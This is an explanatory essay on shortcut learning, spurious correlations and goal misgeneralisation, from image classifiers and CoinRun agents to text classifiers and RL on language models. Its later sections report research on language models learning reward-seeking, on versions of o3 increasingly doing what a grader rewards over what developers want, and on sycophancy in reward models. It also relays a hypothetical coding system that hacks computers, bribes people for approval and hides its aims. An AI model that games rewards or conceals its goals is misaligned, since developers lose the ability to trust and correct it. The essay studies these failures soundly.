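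The type of camera used to take the wrong pictures had a modest effect on a ResNet-50 trained on unmodified ImageNet pictures, changing its accuracy in the matching task by 3.5 points. Training with distorted colours, blur and greyscale reduced the effect to 1.6 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. It also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, although that gain may partly come from less reliance on colour and texture.

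Stojnić and colleagues also found that the networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. For that task, these traces are closer to a core feature than to a shortcut.

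## The same experiments on agents and language models

A classifier that takes a shortcut gives a wrong label, but a program that acts, such as one that plays a video game, can make a long series of competent moves towards the wrong place. For this reason, researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have borrowed the conflict-example design from vision research. They want to predict which of several rules a system will learn in training, whereas vision researchers mostly wanted to stop networks from using the background.

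### The coin at the end of the level

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, just as shape and position gave the same label for every star and moon.

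The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin placed randomly. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would instead show a capability failure.

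The agent often picks up the coin anyway, because the coin may lie on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also found that its agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. (This is not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments.) A success rate of 59% is therefore very weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin.

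When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. But on Waterbirds, even 5% conflict pictures was not enough. The absolute numbers may explain part of the difference, since 2% of the 100,000 training levels in *CoinRun* is 2,000, while Waterbirds has only 240 conflict pictures.

An agent in a maze game needed more variety in training. Its reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large region.

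Another game shows a kind of availability that classifiers don't have. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such intermediate goals partly because these goals come up more often than the reward.

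### When an agent counts as having a goal

To say that an agent pursues the wrong goal, researchers need some way to tell pursuit from mere malfunction. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the average probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals. The right side is the path's average probability if the agent is following fixed rules without a goal. If test reward is low but the left side is larger, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

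The researchers checked this in a small grid. For a policy that went to the goal's old location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the other, which strongly favours the goal explanation because lower values mean higher probability. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the other explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the agent's goal from its behaviour.

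Even there, "the agent's goal" is a loose description, because two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different shortcuts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

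Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond RL. In their version, a model misgeneralises its goal if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there fits some other task. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" includes an example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown letters, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. When then given 6 + 2, Gopher first asked what 6 was. The ten examples fit both the rule "ask for every unknown value" and the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

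Shah and colleagues also reclassify several image shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation. They describe the pneumonia network, for example, as having the "goal" of detecting the hospital. Calling this a goal adds little when the network only outputs labels. The capability condition is more useful because it divides shortcuts in much the same way as the probe experiments did. A pretrained Waterbirds network counts as capable because it needs only a new last layer to classify birds well. The network trained on stacked digits and vehicles with a perfect correlation might not count as capable.

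Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples can't show how common it is. They also acknowledge that the concept does not predict which goal an agent will learn, only that more than one is possible.

### A thousand agents that differ only by seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like the preference for colour over shape that Scimeca and colleagues had found in image classifiers, but *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a narrower explanation.

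The researchers first noticed a flaw in the comparison. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, so lines were invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze, which also cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents.

The first 100 agents had the same design and goal, a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which also determined their training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several navigated well and had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because the green line, like the red one, matches the goal only in shape.

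The agents receive colour as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one, and training gives it no reason to prefer either. A green line looks just like the yellow training line in the green channel but is missing from the red channel, where only the gem remains. The agents' apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

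Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by measuring each agent's preference for a green line over a red one on a black background. That preference explained 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel matters a great deal, but something else must account for the rest.

They then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices. Agent 439 was the only one that both navigated very well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Searching enough measurements will always turn up some unusual agents, but each choice covered 1,000 test levels, so chance in the testing is unlikely to explain a strong preference. A developer who trained ten agents would have about a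 2% chance of getting one with a quirk as rare as agent 439's.

### Predicting which text feature wins

A 2026 experiment on language models went further and tried to predict which of two features a classifier would rely on when both fit the training labels. The researchers chose 37 features of text, such as being in Spanish or containing code, hedged claims or lies. For each pair of features, they trained a classifier on passages that had either both features or neither. Spanish code might be labeled X, for example, and English prose Y. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code.

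Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave usable datasets. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (English code against Spanish prose as well), giving 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that they had the right features.

They compared two main kinds of classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a language model, here the small Qwen3-1.7B, until it gives the right label. The probes used the same model's activations, averaged over the whole passage. The result of a contest is D(A, B), the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A instead of feature B on the conflict passages. The researchers found that one number per feature, its strength s, is enough to approximate all of these results:

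D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work the same way. Suppose language has a strength of 8, code 3 and lying −2. Language should then beat code with odds of about 150 to 1, because their strengths differ by 5, and code should beat lying with the same odds.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, where guessing would give 50%. The formula also explained 74% of the variation in the margins for fine-tuning and 85% for probes. However, each feature in a missing pair had already competed against about 35 others, so its strength could be estimated from those results. The formula can't rate a feature that has never competed.

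For probes, a short calculation explains why the formula works. Suppose the presence of feature A moves the average activation by a vector u_A and its absence moves it by −u_A, and likewise for B. The two training classes then lie at m + u_A + u_B and m − u_A − u_B, where m is the midpoint. A simple probe scores a passage along the line between them, u_A + u_B. A conflict passage that has A but not B lies at m + u_A − u_B, so its score relative to the midpoint is

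(u_A + u_B) · (u_A − u_B) = |u_A|² − |u_B|²

A feature's strength is the square of the distance it moves the activations, as in the linear classifier with two features of different sizes, and the model relies more on the stronger feature. The measured distances described the strengths of features well for probes but less well for fine-tuning, especially for short marks planted in the text, which had more influence than their effect on the activations would suggest.

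### Weak features and the effect of naming them

Language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if the lies in a lie detector's training data also differ from the truthful passages in tone, the detector will probably learn the tone.

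Making the lies more blatant helped only a little. The researchers rewrote passages so that every sentence was absurdly false, claiming for example that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause ocean tides. A classifier trained to separate emotional true passages from unemotional false ones still relied on emotion. On average, intensifying the losing feature moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 in log-odds and probes by only 0.22. Many margins between competing features were 5 to 20, so this usually changed which feature won only when the two were already close. A larger model with 27 billion weights did better. With fine-tuning, all the safety-related features became stronger, harmfulness most of all.

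Naming the intended feature in the prompt worked better for fine-tuning. The prompt might, for instance, say to classify passages by how many figures they contain. Such instructions moved the model towards the named feature in the large majority of contests between two features, including most of those in which the model had favoured the other one. Two rules fit the training data, and the instruction specifies which one the developer intends. The instruction had little effect on probes, even when it came before the passage and could have changed how the model processed the text.

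The effect of adding conflict examples with the intended label depended on their number, not their share of the training set. In another test, the researchers added one of the two conflict combinations in full, such as Spanish prose, and held out the other. The classifier then handled the held-out combination correctly for 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the gap in strength was above about 12.7, mostly for features such as lying.

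### Where one number per feature fails

For most pairs of features, reversing the correlation did not change which one the model learned, as expected if only strength mattered. But a model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, while one trained with confidence paired with sadness learned confidence. The researchers found a few other such exceptions, almost all with fine-tuning, and could not work out what causes them.

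Fine-tuning was also unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. The maze experiments would lead one to expect this change, since two colour channels worked equally well there and the random seed determined which one the agent used.

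An AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers rate the project as slightly less rigorous than an interim report from a research training programme. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they are about 80% confident in the overall story.

Their biggest worry is the passages, which they only spot-checked. A flaw in how the language model writes lies would affect every contest that includes lying and would look just like a stable strength. The researchers ruled out some simple versions of the problem by showing that length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner no better than chance, or barely better. The ranking for probes was also almost the same in four other language models, but that does not help much, since flawed passages could skew the results for every model that reads them.

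### Keeping more than one rule

A developer can try to keep both rules instead of predicting which one the model will learn. Shah and colleagues suggest training a set of functions that all fit the data and consulting a person whenever the functions give different outputs. They warn that requiring unanimity may mean consulting the person too often.

DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in 2022, applies a similar idea to classifiers:

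1. Give one network two or more output layers, called heads, and train each head to label the training set correctly.
2. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled examples from the new setting and penalise them if their answers there are statistically related.
3. Get the correct labels for a few of the new examples, and keep the head that does best on them.

The penalty is the mutual information between the answers a and b of two heads:

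Σ p(a, b) · ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Suppose the stars and moons are equally common in every corner of the unlabelled pictures. If one head classifies by shape and the other by position, their predictions are unrelated and the penalty is zero. If both classify by position, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if the second head always predicts the opposite of the first, so a head can't avoid the penalty by reversing another head's predictions.

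DivDis needs unlabelled data that contain conflict examples, which a developer may not have before the system is in use, and someone who can supply the labels that decide between the heads. Two heads may also be too few if the data contain several shortcuts. The ranking of text features suggests that a two-headed detector could learn language and tone but not lying.

Concept extrapolation does something similar for rewards. It looks for several ways of extending the training reward that assign different rewards in a new setting. In *CoinRun*, an agent built on this idea trained first on ordinary levels and then, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. In one situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck, the new agent went back and fetched the coin. The comparison is not quite fair, because this method requires access to the new levels beforehand, while Langosco and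 colleagues tested agents on a kind of level the agents had never seen.

The new levels show that there are two possible goals, but not which one the developers meant. An agent can sometimes avoid choosing by pursuing both, but a classifier has to give one label.

### What reinforcement learning favours

The same kind of experiment works on language models, which now go through a lot of RL. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often it was right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

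When the suggestion was right at least 50% of the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When it was right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The models seem to have learned the shortcut only when it was more accurate than guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options. A suggestion that is right half the time is therefore a useful clue for a model that struggles with the arithmetic.

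Soubki and colleagues describe the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it becomes

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer. Suppose half of the answers follow the suggestion, and a step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the suggestion rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the reward is not defined in terms of the trait. The equation explains the change between two known versions of a model but does not forecast the next version.

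Forecasting needs assumptions about what makes a trait succeed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that a pattern of reasoning spreads according to how it leads to reward and how likely the model was to use it at the start. These two factors resemble predictivity and availability in the image experiments. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises the starting point and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect.

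*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, meaning that a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just doing the task. It concludes that more diverse training makes this more likely, because a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, while reasoning about reward can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the diversity needed by about the same factor.

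In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on several RL pipelines. They also predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

Moving the coin around in CoinRun fixed the problem because "go right" no longer earned the reward, but that variety would not rule out "do whatever earns reward", which fits every training level as well as the intended rule does. Conflict examples for the reward-seeking rule would have to be cases where the reward differs from what the developers want.

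Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) introduce the problem with two examples, the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. They then used synthetic documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of RL that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect, so the result may depend on the model or on how its developers trained it.

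### From pictures to agents

The same ambiguity arises in agents and language models, because when two rules agree throughout training, neither rewards nor labels can separate them. Some of the regularities also carry over, including the advantage of easily extracted features and the value of examples where the rules disagree. Rankings of which features models prefer carry over less well. For example, the maze agents' apparent preference for colour depended on how a screen encodes yellow.

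RL also has a problem that image classifiers don't, because an agent gets a reward only for actions it tries, while a classifier gets the correct label for every training picture, whatever it answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that open chests with a key, which usually works, or a hammer. When a model rarely tried the hammer, RL removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the model had given to that action. The right rule can therefore disappear just because the model rarely uses it. But models that had seen "switch after the default fails" succeed often enough also applied it to cases where they had never tried the particular action.

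Language models also start with far more knowledge than picture classifiers. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that explained its cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another on documents that explained them by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. ImageNet pretraining also affects which rule a network learns, but mostly by giving it better features, whereas the earlier training here gave each copy a different explanation for the same examples.

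A wrong rule can have worse consequences for an agent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

Their most alarming scenarios go well beyond this evidence. In one, a programming system has learned to get people to approve its code, and it hacks into other computers and bribes people to get that approval. That would require a system that plans towards the wrong goal, understands that its developers want something else and hides the difference. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after it had passed the wall, which shows a persistent habit but none of those abilities.

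## How the literature explains what is wrong with shortcuts

The CoinRun agent and the pneumonia network both did well on the measure their developers used to train them. A researcher needs some other standard to call their behaviour a fault. Researchers who write about shortcuts use several such standards, often without saying which.

### Why papers call a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang studied the papers to find out which standards researchers use. Their first count covered 65 papers, and the version published in 2026 covers 287. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They screened a random 200, kept 49 after discarding irrelevant papers and low-quality preprints, and added 16 often-cited papers from the bibliographies. Both researchers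 read these 65 independently, noted each paper's reasons for treating a correlation as a problem, and agreed on a list of reasons. They then screened the other 513 papers and applied the list to the 222 relevant ones.

| What is wrong with the correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data (generalisability) | 126 | 44% |
| It has nothing to do with the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
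| Using it harms people (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could give several reasons. The low figure for causal definitions is probably the most reliable, since a formal causal definition is easy to recognise. The line between relevance and generalisability is less clear, because some papers call a feature irrelevant mainly because it works only within one dataset.

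The second batch of papers produced no new reasons, but this is weaker evidence because readers who already have a list of reasons tend to fit what they read to it. The search terms also miss papers that study the same behaviour under another name, such as goal misgeneralisation.

The reasons for objecting to a shortcut can conflict. A network that detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it may work at many hospitals, and a doctor would notice the tube too, so the shortcut could be acceptable by the standards of generalisability and human-likeness. It is still harmful, because the network misses patients who have not been treated yet.

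Bell and Wang illustrate the problem with the pneumonia network, which a critic could fault for any of the four main reasons. They write that heat maps showed this network detecting a metal token, but Zech and colleagues made those maps for a separate network they had trained to identify hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues and *The Clever Hans Mirage* make the same mistake. The case for a hospital shortcut is good without the token, but a reader who saw the example in three reviews might think that three groups had checked it.

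### What each reason leaves open

Papers that appeal to generalisability rarely specify which new data they have in mind. No rule can work on all possible data. A rule that is right 99% of the time scores zero on a test set that contains only the remaining 1%. Bell and Wang argue that every correlation fails in some possible distribution, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make them all spurious. They compare this to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

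The argument needs a qualification, because in Waterbirds the species defines the label, and no choice of pictures can break the link between them without a change in the labelling. A developer can therefore coherently ask for a model that works on any picture labelled by the same rule. But no model could fully do this, since in some pictures the bird will be hidden or too blurred to recognise.

Some papers narrow the demand to robustness under "natural" changes, but this leaves open whether a natural change means another city or another continent. A correlation that holds in another city may fail on another continent. *Invariant Risk Minimization* is more precise and requires correlations to hold under interventions that do not act directly on the outcome variable. To apply this test, a developer has to know which variables cause which, and almost nobody knows this for photographs.

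Which parts of an image are relevant depends on the task, and a list of labels describes a task very incompletely. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", a kind of fish, that shows a person posing with a catch. Someone asked to describe the photograph would probably mention the person first. However, ImageNet has categories for tench, sturgeon and scuba diver but none for angler or person, so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant.

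Using human-likeness as a standard requires a good account of how people see, and researchers have only a partial one. Most of the psychology experiments used participants from Western, industrialised societies, and some results on visual perception differ substantially in other societies. It is also unclear how similar a network should be to a person, since it could give the same answers but compute them very differently. In medicine, developers often want a system that does better than people. Participants in several of Malhotra and colleagues' experiments ignored the more predictive feature, which a diagnostic system should not do.

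Harm is the reason with the most obvious practical importance, but it covers very different cases. In CelebA, about 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers often call this link spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that a hair-colour classifier does much harm by using it. Online abuse is a harder case because posts that mention minority groups really are more often abusive, and that correlation is stable. A filter that uses it will still delete innocent posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

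Image generators raise a similar question. A generator that draws most nurses as women and most chief executives of large American companies as men reflects the present world fairly accurately. Whether it should do so is a decision about what the pictures are for, and more data cannot settle it.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is a relationship between the data and what a researcher expects of the model. This seems right, but some judgements of a model are still matters of fact. Once a hospital in Indiana decides it needs a pneumonia detector for its own patients, a test can show whether a given network meets that need. The expectations are a choice, and papers would be easier to compare if they stated them.

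### How the surveys divide the subject

Three general surveys have tried to bring this work together. Their definitions differ, and so do the questions around which they arrange the literature.

| | What makes something a shortcut or spurious | How the survey arranges the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | The rule works on data like the training data and fails on systematically different data | Where shortcuts come from, how to diagnose them, why models learn them |
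| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | The model relies on a feature that is not relevant to the intended task | Ways to detect shortcuts, then ways to mitigate them |
| *The Clever Hans Mirage* | The attribute is non-predictive and occurs with more than one label | Repair methods, by the stage of training at which they act |

Geirhos and colleagues have the widest scope, comparing networks with animals and students and suggesting that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. In one of their examples, rats in a maze seemed to distinguish colours surprisingly well, until experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint. The evidence for this story is thin, since it comes from a conversation in the early 1990s, which the person who told it confirmed by email in 2019. The comparison with education is better supported. Students who learn by rote can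 do well on multiple-choice exams, and essay questions discourage the habit, much as testing on unfamiliar data exposes shortcuts that produce good scores on an ordinary test set.

Researchers also borrow a rule of caution from animal psychology: don't credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. The rule works well for interpreting test results but is a poor guide to what a network has learned internally, since a network can use the background to classify a bird and still encode the bird itself.

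*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is more of a practical manual. It groups detection methods by whether they examine the model's performance, its response to altered inputs, its explanations, or the causal structure of the data. Mitigation can then be applied to the dataset, to the model, or when the model is used.

How hard a shortcut is to detect or remove depends on the method. Many detection methods assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than core features, so they could miss one that is not. Group DRO cannot correct for a cue that appears in every training example of a class, but this case is easy for a method in which a person looks at the model's explanations and marks the pixels it should not use.

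The survey's comparison with its predecessors is a little harsh. It marks Geirhos and colleagues as covering neither detection nor mitigation, although they briefly discuss both.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, first posted in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, sorts repair methods by whether they change the data, the features a network learns, or an already trained network. A 2025 version also covers language models that learn from human ratings. Their reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, can come to favour long answers or answers that agree with the user, using length and agreement as shortcut features for quality.

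That version claims more about model size than its evidence supports. It states that earlier work has proved that adding parameters will not solve the problem and could make it worse. One of the two works it cites is Sagawa and colleagues' study of overparameterised models, in which increasing model size did harm only under reweighting and only in some settings.

The survey acknowledges that the field lacks consistent ways to understand why a model depends on certain features and to check whether a repair worked for the right reasons. Sorting methods by the stage at which they act cannot provide these, because two methods that act at the same stage may work for different reasons.

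### Whether earlier work was about images and limitations

A study that ranked 37 text features by strength describes most earlier work as being about image models and as blaming shortcuts on a limit to what the model can do. It presents its own interest in how models generalise as a departure from that work. There is much better evidence that most earlier work was about image models than that it blamed shortcuts on limited capability.

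*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* states that most work on detecting and mitigating shortcuts has dealt with vision and classification, and 26 of the 29 datasets it lists contain pictures or video. The 2025 version of *The Clever Hans Mirage* lists 45 datasets, of which 26 are in its vision category, five more consist of chest X-rays, and only seven are text. *Robustness to Spurious Correlation*, a 2024 review, also calls for more attention to language.

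Dataset counts measure research effort imperfectly, since a single text dataset can support many papers, and language has at least two surveys of its own. Still, the sources all suggest the same imbalance. Convenience may be one reason, as Geirhos and colleagues say they chose mostly visual examples partly because these are easy to show.

Bell and Wang's figures do not show whether the second part of the claim is true. Bell and Wang recorded why a paper objects to a correlation, but not whether it attributes the failure to a missing ability, or whether it aims to repair the model or to understand it. The 44% of papers that appeal to generalisability therefore cannot be counted as seeing a limitation. A paper can object to relying on backgrounds because this fails on new data, and then spend all its experiments on why networks prefer them. The evidence has to come from what individual papers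 say.

Some papers focus on detecting and correcting spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) starts from an "urgent need" for methods that do both, and compares correction methods when data are scarce and the correlations are strong. The two later general surveys are also mostly about detection and repair.

Geirhos and colleagues are harder to classify. They write that shortcut learning "is to be avoided" and call it a key roadblock to trustworthy machine learning. But they also describe the resulting errors as "neither a failure to learn nor a failure to generalise at all". Their example is a network that labels an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty, having generalised far beyond photographs of guitars, but in a direction nobody wanted. One of their four closing recommendations is to find out what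 makes a solution easy to learn by separating the effects of a network's design, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

Another explanation in the literature is that networks always learn the easiest possible solution. This claim can't be tested without a separate measure of ease, because one can call whatever the network learned the easiest solution. Results from experiments that set the difficulty in advance fit the claim less neatly. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with staircase functions, for example, the network learned parts of both features at once.

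Other papers first try to explain how networks choose features. Hermann and Lampinen studied which of several useful features a network uses and what happens to the ones it does not need. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* measures how predictivity and availability combine, and its main result is not a new repair method. Both used images in some of their experiments. Much of the theory, such as the work on gradient starvation and geometric skews, also explains the choice of feature before proposing any remedy.

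As far as the surveys show, the claim fairly describes where most of the effort went. But it would be wrong to infer that researchers on image models had neglected the question of how models generalise, and those who made the claim cite several of these papers themselves. Nobody seems to have counted the papers, which would mean taking a sample like Bell and Wang's and recording what each paper measures and what result would count as success.

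### What each framing measures and predicts

The two framings share most of their experiments but differ in which result matters. Researchers can use a conflict example for either, and may use one framing in a paper's introduction and the other in its discussion.

| | Limitation framing | Generalisation framing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can developers stop the model from using this cue? | Why did training produce this rule and not another that fits? |
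| Main measurement | Accuracy lost on conflict examples, such as worst-group accuracy | Which feature the model follows, and how this changes with predictivity, availability, design and data |
| Success | Higher accuracy on conflict examples at little cost elsewhere | A correct forecast of the rule before anyone tests the model |
| Prediction | Better methods, more data or more capable models will reduce the problem | Shortcuts will persist wherever several rules fit, and will change when the data or the inductive bias changes |

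Suppose a developer predicts that a network will rely on the background, trains it, and finds a worst-group accuracy of 7%. Under the limitation framing the result is a bad model, while under the generalisation framing it is a correct prediction. If a new loss function raises the score to 90% and nobody understands why, that is a success under the first framing but an unexplained observation under the second.

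The word "limitation" covers two claims that papers rarely separate. The first is that the model lacks an ability, which the probe experiments mostly ruled out for pretrained networks on Waterbirds. The second is that the model does not do what its developers need, and much of the repair literature relies only on this second claim.

### The case for treating shortcuts as limitations

The errors harm people. Explaining why a network relies on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung does not help a patient whose collapsed lung it misses because there is no tube. Engineers also often fix problems before anyone fully understands them, and a public score gives many research teams a common target. Researchers working this way on Waterbirds found that balancing the groups works about as well as much more elaborate methods. This useful result did not depend on a theory of feature learning.

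Some predictions based on this framing have also been correct. Pretraining on more images generally improved worst-group accuracy after researchers retrained the last layer, and larger versions of CLIP lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds. Neither result would be easy to explain if shortcuts had nothing to do with ability.

The main reply is that a score measures progress only on shortcuts already identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual evaluation checks whether a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it now uses the features relevant to the task.

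The choice of tests adds to the difficulty. Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests on which most current models struggle. This is a sensible use of limited research time, but because researchers retire the tests that models pass, the remaining tests will always make current models look limited, however good the models become.

A deeper objection is that the same behaviour can count as a limitation or a success depending on the label. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the bird became the shortcut, but kept the same kind of network, pretraining and correlation. The developers' intention changed, and the training data contain very little information about that intention. Better methods can help only if they add such information, for example through group labels, a written instruction or balanced examples. A defender of the limitation framing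 can accept this and reply that the purpose of the repair literature is to find ways to add it with little effort.

### The case for treating shortcuts as evidence of how models generalise

A developer cannot write an example where a shortcut and the intended rule conflict if nobody has thought of the shortcut. Waiting for the failure is also a poor plan for some systems. If a language model has learned to seek reward rather than do the task, the first clear conflict between the two may not come until the model is deployed. A theory that predicts which rule a model will learn would help before then, and it would apply even when the model has every ability the task requires.

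Explanations can also help researchers fix shortcuts. For example, the theory of memorisation gives a reason why reweighting needs early stopping in large models. Benchmark scores alone would show this pattern but give no reason to expect it on the next dataset.

Shortcuts can also be seen as a by-product of ignoring some differences between inputs, which any model must do to generalise. Geirhos and colleagues note that an object classifier should ignore where in the picture the object is, but that the same tendency is harmful when it discards features that matter. *The Clever Hans Mirage* makes a similar point about simplicity bias, which can help a network find a good rule as well as a bad one. Without this bias, nothing would favour one rule over the countless others that fit the training data.

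But the forecasts so far are modest. The best ones concern artificial features, or pairs of text features that had each been tested in dozens of other pairs. For a natural feature such as the water behind a duck, researchers can estimate availability in several ways, but they usually find out which feature the network relies on by training and testing it. The limitation framing recommends the same procedure. Predictions can also fail for reasons outside the theory, as when the random seed determines which colour channel a maze agent uses.

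Explanation can also become an excuse, because one can describe almost any failure afterwards as a reasonable response to the training data. Such a description is informative only if it rules something out. The availability account passed a test of this kind when researchers converted the Waterbirds backgrounds to greyscale.

### Causal confusion as both kinds of problem

Some alignment researchers argued in 2022 that when large models are trained in the standard way on a fixed dataset, shortcuts could limit what the models can do and make them pursue the wrong aims. They call a model causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what in its environment.

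Their example is a model that predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. It cannot see the weather, which influences both. Suppose that people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of other days. In one town, 90% of the people in shorts are out in the sun, and in another only 40% are. The chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream is then

first town: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

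second town: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%

A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from each town will predict 55.5% for everyone, which is wrong in both towns. Ten times as much data from the same towns would not change the prediction. The model needs information about the town or the weather, or training data with the same mix of weather as the place where it is used. By this argument, more data is an incomplete solution, even if it is very diverse.

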